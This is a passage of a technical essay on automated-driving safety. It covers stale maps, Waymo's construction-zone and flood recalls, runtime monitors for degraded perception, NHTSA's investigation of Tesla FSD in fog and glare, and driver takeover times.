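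Alarms are also less reliable when changes are rare. A hypothetical change detector might flag 95% of stale segments and wrongly flag 1% of accurate ones. With a monthly map update, about 40 segments in 1,000 are stale. The detector flags 38 of them and about 10 accurate ones, so four in five alarms are correct. With a daily update, only about 1.4 segments in 1,000 are stale, and roughly one alarm in nine is correct. An operator that updates its map more often therefore also needs a better change detector, or its cars will slow down for changes that never happened.

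Operators can filter out false alarms by waiting until several cars report the same change. That works for a repainted crosswalk but leaves the first few cars unprotected. For a possible lane closure, one report might be enough reason to route other cars around the area until a person has checked it, since an unnecessary detour adds only a few minutes.

### Building the map while driving

Online mapping replaces the stored lane map with one that a network draws from current camera images, sometimes with lidar. It shows the lane edges, crosswalks and kerbs around the vehicle. This map cannot be months old, but it covers only what the sensors can see, and the network may have to infer where a lane runs when a lorry or snow hides it.

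Benchmarks have made these networks look better than they are. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that more than 80% of the evaluation samples in nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. A network could therefore score well by recognising a place and reproducing its memorised layout. When the researchers separated the training and test locations, some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision on a 100-point scale. A network that has memorised its training streets has in effect stored a map, which can go out of date.

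Bad weather affects networks that build maps from live sensor data, as it does pedestrian detectors. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested 31 of these networks under 29 kinds of sensor corruption, and their performance dropped considerably in adverse weather and when sensors failed.

Many researchers now combine the two approaches by giving the network an old map as well as sensor data. It is hard to teach the network when to ignore the map. If every map in training is accurate, the network can reach a low error by copying it, and it will copy an outdated one too. *Mind the Map!* (2023) trained a network with deliberately incomplete, imprecise and outdated maps, and it drew better maps than a network that used sensors alone.

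Such artificial errors may differ from real roadworks, because random noise moves each line slightly, whereas a road crew might remove one lane and leave its neighbours untouched. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) is a dataset that pairs sensor recordings with a current map and a realistic older version. It splits each difference between the maps into small changes to individual map elements, so researchers can check separately whether a network updates the changed lane and preserves the others. Training on these realistic maps considerably narrowed the gap between performance on artificial and real changes.

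Mapped and map-light vehicles therefore differ partly in degree. A mapped vehicle has information about lanes hidden from its sensors and can check sensor data against the map, but the operator must survey each city and keep the survey current. A map-light vehicle can drive on unsurveyed roads and avoids the error of trusting an old lane layout. It still needs a navigation map to plan its route, though, and that map may still include a ramp that has closed. It also has fewer independent sources of information, so it depends more on perception in bad weather.

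Crash records are not yet enough to determine how detailed maps affect the safety of automated driving. Waymo uses such maps in driverless taxis, while Tesla, the best-known proponent of relying less on them, sells its system mainly as driver assistance with a human supervising. The two companies also use different sensors, so a difference in their crash rates could not be attributed to maps alone.

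### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Waymo's cars began driving on California freeways without a human driver in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The following spring, the cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of these events.

Six of the incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned by road authorities. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of and response to closures.

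The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to issue a recall.

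The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved the car's recognition of construction zones and its response to emergency vehicles in them. It also gave the zones more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Besides updating the software, Waymo changed its procedures for identifying planned closures and expanded remote staff's ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

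The change in speed addressed a danger that passenger Elliot Slade described in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. During a ride in May, he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. When a car enters a closed lane at walking pace, workers have time to move and remote staff have time to respond, but they may not at freeway speed.

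### Eleven more events and a ban

Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane events after the remedy, between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November. The company says none caused a collision or injury.

Three days before the last group, Waymo had tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this step as a software update, while IT之家's *Waymo 召回近 4500 辆 Robotaxi 自动驾驶车辆，高速运营遭加州官方叫停*, a Chinese article that relays Reuters, describes it as a change to the approved scope of operation. A change of scope would limit where or when the cars drive but might not change their ability to recognise a closure. On 9 November, cones marked the closed lanes, so the cars had a visible cue even if their closure data were incomplete.

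Two incidents drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV's account in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes this as one incident, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes separate occasions.

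The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing all lanes of traffic. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A moving police roadblock can start without notice, so even a perfect map of planned closures would not have included it.

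On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), but it continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

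Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, the same day as its recall over the hidden police officer in Austin. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As of 30 November, the cars remained off the freeways and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

The counts do not show whether the June update made closed-lane events less frequent, because the number of vehicles and the service area grew between the two periods. The 13 spring events fell within 38 days and the 11 autumn events within 40. A fair comparison would need the freeway miles driven in each period or, better, the number of closures the cars passed. The autumn events do show that the update was not sufficient, which matters for how much a safety assessment should rely on a remedy before it has been shown to work on the road.

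### Missing data, missed cones and wrong priorities

A car can enter a closed lane because it had no data about the closure, because it did not recognise the cones or signs, or because its planning software routed it into the lane anyway. Each cause needs a different fix, although one event can involve all three.

Missing closure data probably contributed to the failures in Phoenix. Authorities had planned those construction zones, so an operator could have added them to its maps or routed its cars elsewhere. Waymo later changed its procedures for planned closures, which suggests that the earlier ones were inadequate. But better data would only partly solve the problem, because crews also close lanes at short notice after a crash or a burst pipe. The cars should have responded correctly to the signs at the ramps even without closure data.

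To recognise a closure, the software has to treat a row of cones as a boundary as well as detect each cone. US federal guidance allows the gap between cones along a closed lane, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph road, that is 130 feet (40 metres), several times the length of a car. An obstacle detector that correctly marks every cone as solid will also correctly mark these gaps as empty, so avoiding the cones is not enough to keep the car out of the closed lane.

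A car can correctly recognise a closed lane and still drive into it if its planner sets the wrong priorities. Many planners give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 50 to entering a closed lane and 10,000 to a collision. If it estimates a 1% risk that a slow lorry ahead will cause a collision, staying in lane has an expected penalty of 100, so the car enters the closed lane. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 500 would prevent this, but a fixed penalty that is too high could stop the car from using an empty closed lane to avoid a near-certain crash. Often the best option is to stay in lane and slow down, but the planner can choose it only if it is among the options considered.

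Engineers can separate the causes by replaying a recorded drive in simulation. They first add the lane closure to the map and check whether the car avoids the lane. They then remove the closure from the map and give the planner a perfect description of the cones. If the car still enters the lane in this second test, the planner is at fault. If it avoids the lane in both tests, either correction would have prevented that event, and a careful operator would make both.

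The public description of the autumn events is less specific. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", which he attributes to the DMV but links to Waymo's recall filing. The phrase could cover both recognition and planning. Until Waymo publishes a more precise cause, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update failed at the tasks it was meant to improve or the cars met a new kind of closure.

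### Floodwater that the car detected

An automated car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget places the incident behind this recall in San Antonio, Texas.

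The planner had already received a warning and responded by slowing the car, so a better water detector alone would not have helped. Slowing is reasonable for a puddle, but in deep water a car can lose control or float at any speed. The software needs a rule for uncertain depth, such as stopping before the water unless there is good evidence that the road is passable.

A stored map could supply some of that evidence. Still water is level, so the software can read the height of the water's edge from the map and subtract the mapped height of the road's lowest point. If the edge is at 12.40 metres and the lowest point is at 11.95 metres, the water there is 45 centimetres deep. A map that is years old can still give the right depth, provided that nobody has rebuilt the road and the flood has not washed part of it away.

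On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

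Keeping cars away from likely floods depends on accurate forecasts and on restricting the right roads. Later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The April limits applied to higher-speed roads, so some of the cars that entered floodwater may have been on slower streets that the limits did not cover. Suspending all service avoids that gap but leaves every passenger in the city without a ride.

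## Recognising that perception has degraded

A vehicle can slow down or request help in fog only if its software recognises that the fog has weakened the detector. This task, called degradation detection, is difficult because the detector gives the same output when it misses a pedestrian as when nobody is there.

### Why a missed pedestrian raises no alarm

A detector outputs scores only for the objects it reports. If it misses the only pedestrian in an image, it outputs an empty list, as it would for an empty road, and the rest of the software has no low score to act on. In the earlier fog example, the pedestrian's score fell to 0.27 and the threshold removed the detection. Software could keep such rejected candidates and treat a sudden increase in them as a warning. But ordinary streets also produce many weak candidates, and this method would miss a pedestrian completely hidden by fog because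 the detector would have no candidate to reject.

High scores can also mislead. The last layer calculates the number z behind each score from the features h:

z = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b to fit the training images, but it does not control the score of an image unlike any of them. Suppose b is zero and an unusual light source doubles every feature. A z of 2 becomes 4, and the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence of a person.

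Engineers add runtime monitors to check the detector's inputs and outputs during the drive. Hodge and colleagues describe them as a way to test whether assumptions made during design still hold on the road. An operator needs a plan for each alarm that covers the vehicle's immediate response and the later repair.

### What each monitor can detect

| Monitor | Input | Alarm condition | What it misses |
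|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-lens and visibility check | Camera images | Low sharpness or contrast, or many pixels at maximum brightness | Small patches of glare; unfamiliar objects in clear images |
| Calibrated confidence | Detector scores | Low scores on reported objects | Objects with no detection |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several networks | Large differences between networks | Objects that every network misses |
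| Feature distance | The detector's internal features | Features far from those seen in training | Unusual people in familiar scenes |
| Reconstruction | Images or tracks | A large error when a network reproduces the input | Unfamiliar inputs that are easy to reproduce |
| Sensor disagreement | Detections from different sensors | An object that only one sensor reports | Objects that every sensor misses |
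| Consistency over time | Tracks | An object that vanishes in plain view or keeps changing label | Objects never detected |
| Design-domain check | Location, time, speed and weather | A condition outside the design limits | Failures inside the limits |

A visibility check can estimate fog density by comparing the contrast of lane markings at different distances. In the fog model given earlier, contrast is multiplied by e^(−βd) over a distance d. If identical markings have 45% as much contrast at 50 metres as at 10 metres, β is 0.02 per metre, the same density as in the earlier example. The estimate needs visible markings and covers only the road between them, so a bank of dust farther ahead may not affect it.

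Averages over a whole image can also hide a local problem. With the camera from the earlier example of children's height, an adult 50 metres away covers about 68 by 20 pixels, or 0.07% of a two-megapixel image. Glare over 1% of the image could easily hide that person without triggering an alarm set at 5%. If engineers lowered the threshold to 1%, street lamps and reflections might trigger the alarm every night.

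Tesla cars have caused minor damage at low speed while using a feature that moves a parked car without a driver in it. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists the vehicle's response to camera blockage as one possible cause.

Calibration makes confidence scores match observed accuracy, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. One common method divides the raw score z by a constant T, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of training. When T is 2, a z of 2 gives a confidence score of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Detections stay in the same order, so the method doesn't help the detector find more pedestrians. The right value of T can also change with the location, as the score differences between Florez-Zela's two video datasets suggest.

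An ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If five networks all score an object at 0.6, their outputs consistently indicate moderate evidence. If they give 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is still 0.6, but the spread shows that the result depends on which network the vehicle uses. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. If all five were trained on the same images, they may also share the same gaps and all classify a person lying on the road as background.

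Feature-distance monitors compare the current features with their mean μ and covariance Σ in the training data:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A large D indicates an unfamiliar scene, which is not always dangerous. Unusual houses in a new city may raise D without affecting pedestrian detection, while a wheelchair user on a familiar street may barely change it.

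Sensor disagreement gives more direct evidence of a miss. If lidar returns a person-sized cluster of points 40 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. Before drawing that conclusion, the software must check that the object is within both sensors' view and that their timestamps match. It may still be unable to identify which sensor is wrong, because radar, for example, can report a reflection where there is no obstacle.

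The benefit of comparing sensors also depends on them failing for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.25% of cases. If dense fog hides 1% of pedestrians from both sensors, they miss at least 1% together, and comparing their outputs does not reveal those misses.

A consistency monitor could have raised an alarm in Tempe, where the system kept changing its label for an object that stayed in view. Such a monitor needs several images to distinguish a fault from ordinary noise, and it must not report an error when a pedestrian disappears behind a van. A frozen camera is a particular problem for this method because a repeated image produces consistent detections.

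Checks against the operational design domain require measurable limits. A rule that excludes "heavy fog" is of little use until engineers turn it into a minimum visibility that the vehicle can estimate. Faulty inputs can also make the check fail. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives Fahrenheit from another part of the system. A reading of 30°F, which is below freezing, would then be read as 30°C, a warm day.

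### Results on driving data

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested monitors for software that predicts the paths of road users. Their method takes the recorded movement of an object and splits it into two halves. A network forecasts the second half from the first, and the monitor calculates how strongly the network's internal features h would have to change to reduce the forecasting error L:

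S = ‖∇ₕL‖₂

A high score S indicates unfamiliar movement. The method needs no future data, because both halves have already happened. It also leaves the original prediction network unchanged.

The main test used the Shifts dataset, with 388,406 training sequences and 36,804 test sequences. The test data added two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. In three further tests on the Argoverse dataset, the researchers removed one kind of movement from training and checked whether the monitor recognised it as new.

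The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar example higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Unfamiliar examples | Best older method | De Vita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 79.2% |

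Reconstruction error did no better than chance on the Shifts data, at 50.0%. It can be high for familiar but complicated movements and low for strange but simple ones. Scoring by the forecasting error itself gave only 51.0%, so the improvement came from the gradient.

An AUROC of 71% is still low for a safety alarm, and improving on older methods does not by itself make a monitor usable in a vehicle. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes both followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only about 6% of the unfamiliar scenes. To flag 95% of them, the monitor would also have to flag about 81% of the familiar ones. The actual distributions may differ.

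The Shifts test also treats every scene from a new city as one to flag, even if the software predicted the movement correctly. De Vita and colleagues tested more directly whether their score indicated danger, using a driving simulator. The score was better than similar methods at identifying collisions one second ahead. At 30 mph, that is too late to stop, though braking would still reduce the impact. The method needs a recorded path, so it cannot warn of a pedestrian the detector has never found.

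### Why most alarms can be false

As with map changes, even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose dangerous degradation occurs in 1 minute per 1,000, and a monitor flags 95% of degraded minutes and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it would correctly flag 95 minutes and wrongly flag 999.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 degraded minutes | 95 | 5 |
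| 99,900 normal minutes | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. A driver would get a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes and a correct one every 17.5 hours, and might learn to ignore both. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would also have 300 degraded minutes a day with no alarm.

If a stricter threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and sensitivity to 80%, about 44% of alarms are correct, but the monitor misses 20 degraded minutes instead of 5.

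Combining monitors can help if their errors are independent. If the system used two monitors like the first one and raised an alarm only when both triggered, sensitivity would be about 90% and the false-alarm rate 0.01%, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. But a low sun might trigger both monitors while the detector is working well, and the combined false-alarm rate would then be much higher than 0.01%.

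Using weather information is an easier way to improve an alarm. If dangerous degradation occurs in one minute in five on a foggy morning, 96% of the original monitor's alarms are correct. The vehicle could use a more sensitive threshold whenever a forecast, its wipers or reports from other vehicles indicate bad conditions, though this would not help with a sudden cloud of dust on a clear day.

With 95 correct alarms for every 999 false ones, a response is worthwhile if its benefit in a minute when perception is degraded is more than about 10.5 times the harm it does in a normal minute. Slowing down slightly and leaving a larger gap may meet this threshold, but stopping in a motorway lane probably would not. A vehicle can therefore respond gently to a weak alarm and reserve takeover requests and stops for stronger evidence.

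### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

US regulators have investigated crashes on public roads in which degradation detection apparently failed in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, including its earlier beta versions. FSD is a Level 2 driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other road users. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also developed a degradation detection system and sent it to cars in a software update.

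On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian and another with a reported injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each crash happened after the car had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility.

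By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine incidents, with one death and one injury in total. It closed the evaluation that day and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can pursue a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026).

The 2024 evaluation began with FSD's reaction to low visibility, while the 2026 analysis concerns a more specific alleged defect, which is that FSD fails to recognise when its perception has degraded and warn the driver. A driver may notice fog but cannot directly tell how far the software's detection range has fallen.

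NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted drivers only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A consistency monitor might flag the loss of a tracked vehicle, but it would have nothing to compare if FSD had never detected the vehicle.

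If a system detects degraded perception only when an obstacle appears, even automatic braking can come too late. Suppose dust cuts the detection range to 50 metres while a car is travelling at 65 mph. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop and would hit a stationary obstacle at about 42 mph. To stop in time, it would have to slow to 52 mph before the obstacle came into range. The system therefore has to detect the shorter range while the road still appears empty, and earlier still if a driver has to respond.

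Tesla told NHTSA that its updated degradation detector might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. The update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes, and by Tesla's analysis it would probably have made no difference in the other six. When the engineering analysis opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

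NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening summary of EA26002, raises concerns about the updated detector as well and lists six more recent incidents for review. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period because limits in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

The nine incidents show how the system can fail but not how often. If FSD recognises fog and the driver slows down in time, there is no crash to report. To estimate the detector's sensitivity, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encountered dangerously poor visibility and how often it then gave a useful warning.

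### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of the data needed to judge the detector, including how long after fog or another obstruction first comes into view FSD recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages. It also asks for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

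Several of NHTSA's requests concern two classifiers, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Tesla must state how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and give the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These figures are needed to repeat the alarm calculation with real data. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of low visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes affected misses.

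In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If most alerts were false, a less prominent warning might annoy drivers less. But it could be easier to overlook when the cameras had really deteriorated, so NHTSA also asks for any tests of how the change affected drivers' responses.

NHTSA also asks which cars have "direct photon-counting", how Tesla tested it and whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe thresholds because of it. Tesla said in April 2025 that the feature eliminates degradation from glare. The term probably means that the network receives raw readings from the image sensor before the camera's usual processing. Raw readings could preserve faint differences that processing removes, but they cannot restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum.

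The agency also seeks all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it says appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document's contents are not public and that its title could be literal, ironic or specific to one technical scenario. The title alone does not show that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake.

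NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they match the system's abilities. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in fog, particularly if the car gives no alert.

The investigation had not produced a recall by mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as under way. The article covers a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car at a closed freeway scene on 13 October, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash cannot yet count as further evidence in EA26002.

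Tesla later began to release FSD version 15. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that it adapts better to bad weather, and UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* repeats a claim of a 25-fold improvement in a measure of critical interventions. Tesla did not publish the underlying numbers. Version 15 also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles, which makes a timely alert that perception has degraded more important.

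A recall might not settle the matter either. NHTSA closed EA22002, an earlier engineering analysis of Tesla's Autopilot, after the company recalled the cars for insufficient controls against misuse. The agency immediately opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk defending the removal of radar. He said that camera vision had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information, and that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network. The first argument has a sound technical basis, because a radar reflection from a metal sign can resemble an obstacle, and if the camera detects nothing there, the software has to decide whether to brake.

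The record on false braking only partly supports this argument. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), complaints about sudden slowing rose when Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, although publicity about a recall may have contributed. After software updates, complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, and NHTSA closed its investigation. Cameras can evidently operate without frequent false braking, but complaint counts do not show whether the system has become better at recognising hazards or brakes less often because it misses more of them.

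Tesla also cites its fleet's crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla's figure for the US average is 699,000 miles, but that comparison mixes different cars and crash definitions.

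Even the narrower comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors. Drivers choose when to use FSD and can intervene before it crashes, so the figures reflect the driver and the system together, on the roads where they used it. All of the Teslas in the comparison could also have the same cameras. The overall crash rate can be low even if the system performs poorly in fog, because few of the miles are driven in fog.

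Musk's comparison with human eyes supports a weaker conclusion than his. People drive without radar, and a camera-based car could be as safe as a careful person in fog if it recognised its limits and slowed down. The case for cameras alone therefore depends heavily on degradation detection, the function under investigation in EA26002. Without another kind of sensor, the software has to judge the cameras mainly from their own images. Comparing images from overlapping cameras can reveal dirt on one lens, but the same fog or low sun can affect them all.

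In fusion tests by Palladin, Park and their colleagues, adding radar or lidar improved detection at long range or in fog, which is part of the case for using varied sensors. A blocked camera made detection worse unless the software recognised the blockage, so extra sensors can add errors as well as information.

The quality of the radar matters too. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying the news site Electrek, says that Musk privately accepted that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but thought no suitable radar existed at the time. This second-hand account of a private message is weak evidence of Tesla's reasoning. Still, the tests by Palladin and Park do not show that the older radar Tesla removed would have prevented any of the nine incidents.

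Overall, the evidence favours a second kind of sensor for driving in poor visibility, provided that the software can recognise when each sensor is unreliable. A fairer test of Tesla's choice would be to drive the same cars with the same software through glare, fog and dust, with and without a modern radar, and count both missed obstacles and false braking. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons it has made between versions and configurations, and those comparisons could provide part of that evidence.

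## Handing control to a driver in the seat

When an automated car misses a hazard, the driver can still prevent a crash by noticing it and responding while there is room to stop. A Level 2 driver cannot count on a warning, which is the concern behind EA26002. But a Level 3 driver may read or watch a film until the automated driving system requests a takeover.

### From noticing to safe control

During a takeover, the driver notices an alarm or a hazard, looks at the road, works out what is happening, decides whether to brake or steer, moves hands and feet to the controls, and acts. Some of these stages can overlap. For example, the driver can move a foot towards the brake while checking the mirrors. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving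 and processing the alarm.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm, or the start of the critical event, to the driver's first input, which several studies define as turning the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can have a short takeover time and still swerve into an occupied lane. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. To measure safe control, researchers also have to record how close the car came to a collision and how violently it moved.

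### The time available

If the car does not brake for the hazard itself, the driver has

t = D/v − v/2a

where D is the distance at which the hazard becomes visible, v the speed and a the deceleration. At 30 m/s (67 mph), with the hazard visible at 100 metres and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 64 metres for braking. It covers the other 36 metres in about 1.2 seconds, and every stage of the takeover has to fit into that time. A one-second glance at a navigation screen uses most of it.

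A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking travels 82 metres in that time and hits the hazard at about 57 mph. To stop in time, that driver would have to see the hazard from 146 metres away or drive at no more than 51 mph.

Steering around the hazard can take less distance than braking. Moving 2 metres sideways at 3 m/s² takes about 1.2 seconds, which leaves the driver 2.2 seconds to take over instead of 1.2. But the driver has to use some of that time to check that the next lane is clear, and has to bring the car back under control afterwards.

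### Results from 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one per experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how the average takeover time changed when researchers varied one factor within a study.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on average takeover time |
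|---|---|
| More time before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

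At 30 m/s, a car travels 40 metres in the 1.33 seconds that a handheld device adds, more than the whole takeover distance in the example above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted display could be safer. They found no consistent effect of age, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

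Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds in experiments that allowed 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds in those that allowed 7. In another experiment, with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. They may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long average takeover time can reflect care as well as slowness. If a manufacturer shortened the time available, drivers would take over faster but probably less well.

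The average was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. The shorter Level 2 average does not show that a Level 2 driver is the safer fallback, because the Level 2 participants were responsible for watching the road, while experiments at higher levels more often gave people another task. Real Level 2 drivers also do not always watch the road.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

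A car that allows ten seconds for a takeover is safe whether the driver takes three seconds or nine. Only drivers who take longer than that are in danger, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how many of them there are.

Response times have a long upper tail. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. As a rough illustration, suppose individual times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The median is then 2.4 seconds, but one driver in 20 takes more than 5.3 seconds, one in 100 more than 7.4, and about one in 600 more than 10. In a fleet that requests 100,000 takeovers a day, about 160 would take more than ten seconds.

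The slowest takeovers probably take longer than the published data show. Published averages leave out participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time, and few experiments include people who are drunk or have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a high average takeover time also had a wide spread of times, so the average is somewhat informative. But they warn that crashes may come from extremely rare takeover times, and they decline to derive a safe time limit from their data.

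Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. A simulator cannot injure anyone, so participants may feel less pressure to respond quickly. But most of the studies also tested the same people under several conditions, and someone who has just handled one takeover expects another, while a driver on the road might go months without one. The first problem may make measured takeovers too slow and the second too fast, and no fixed number of seconds can correct for them. The direction of an effect, such as slower takeovers with a phone in the hand, is more likely to carry over to real roads than its size.

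### Automation complacency

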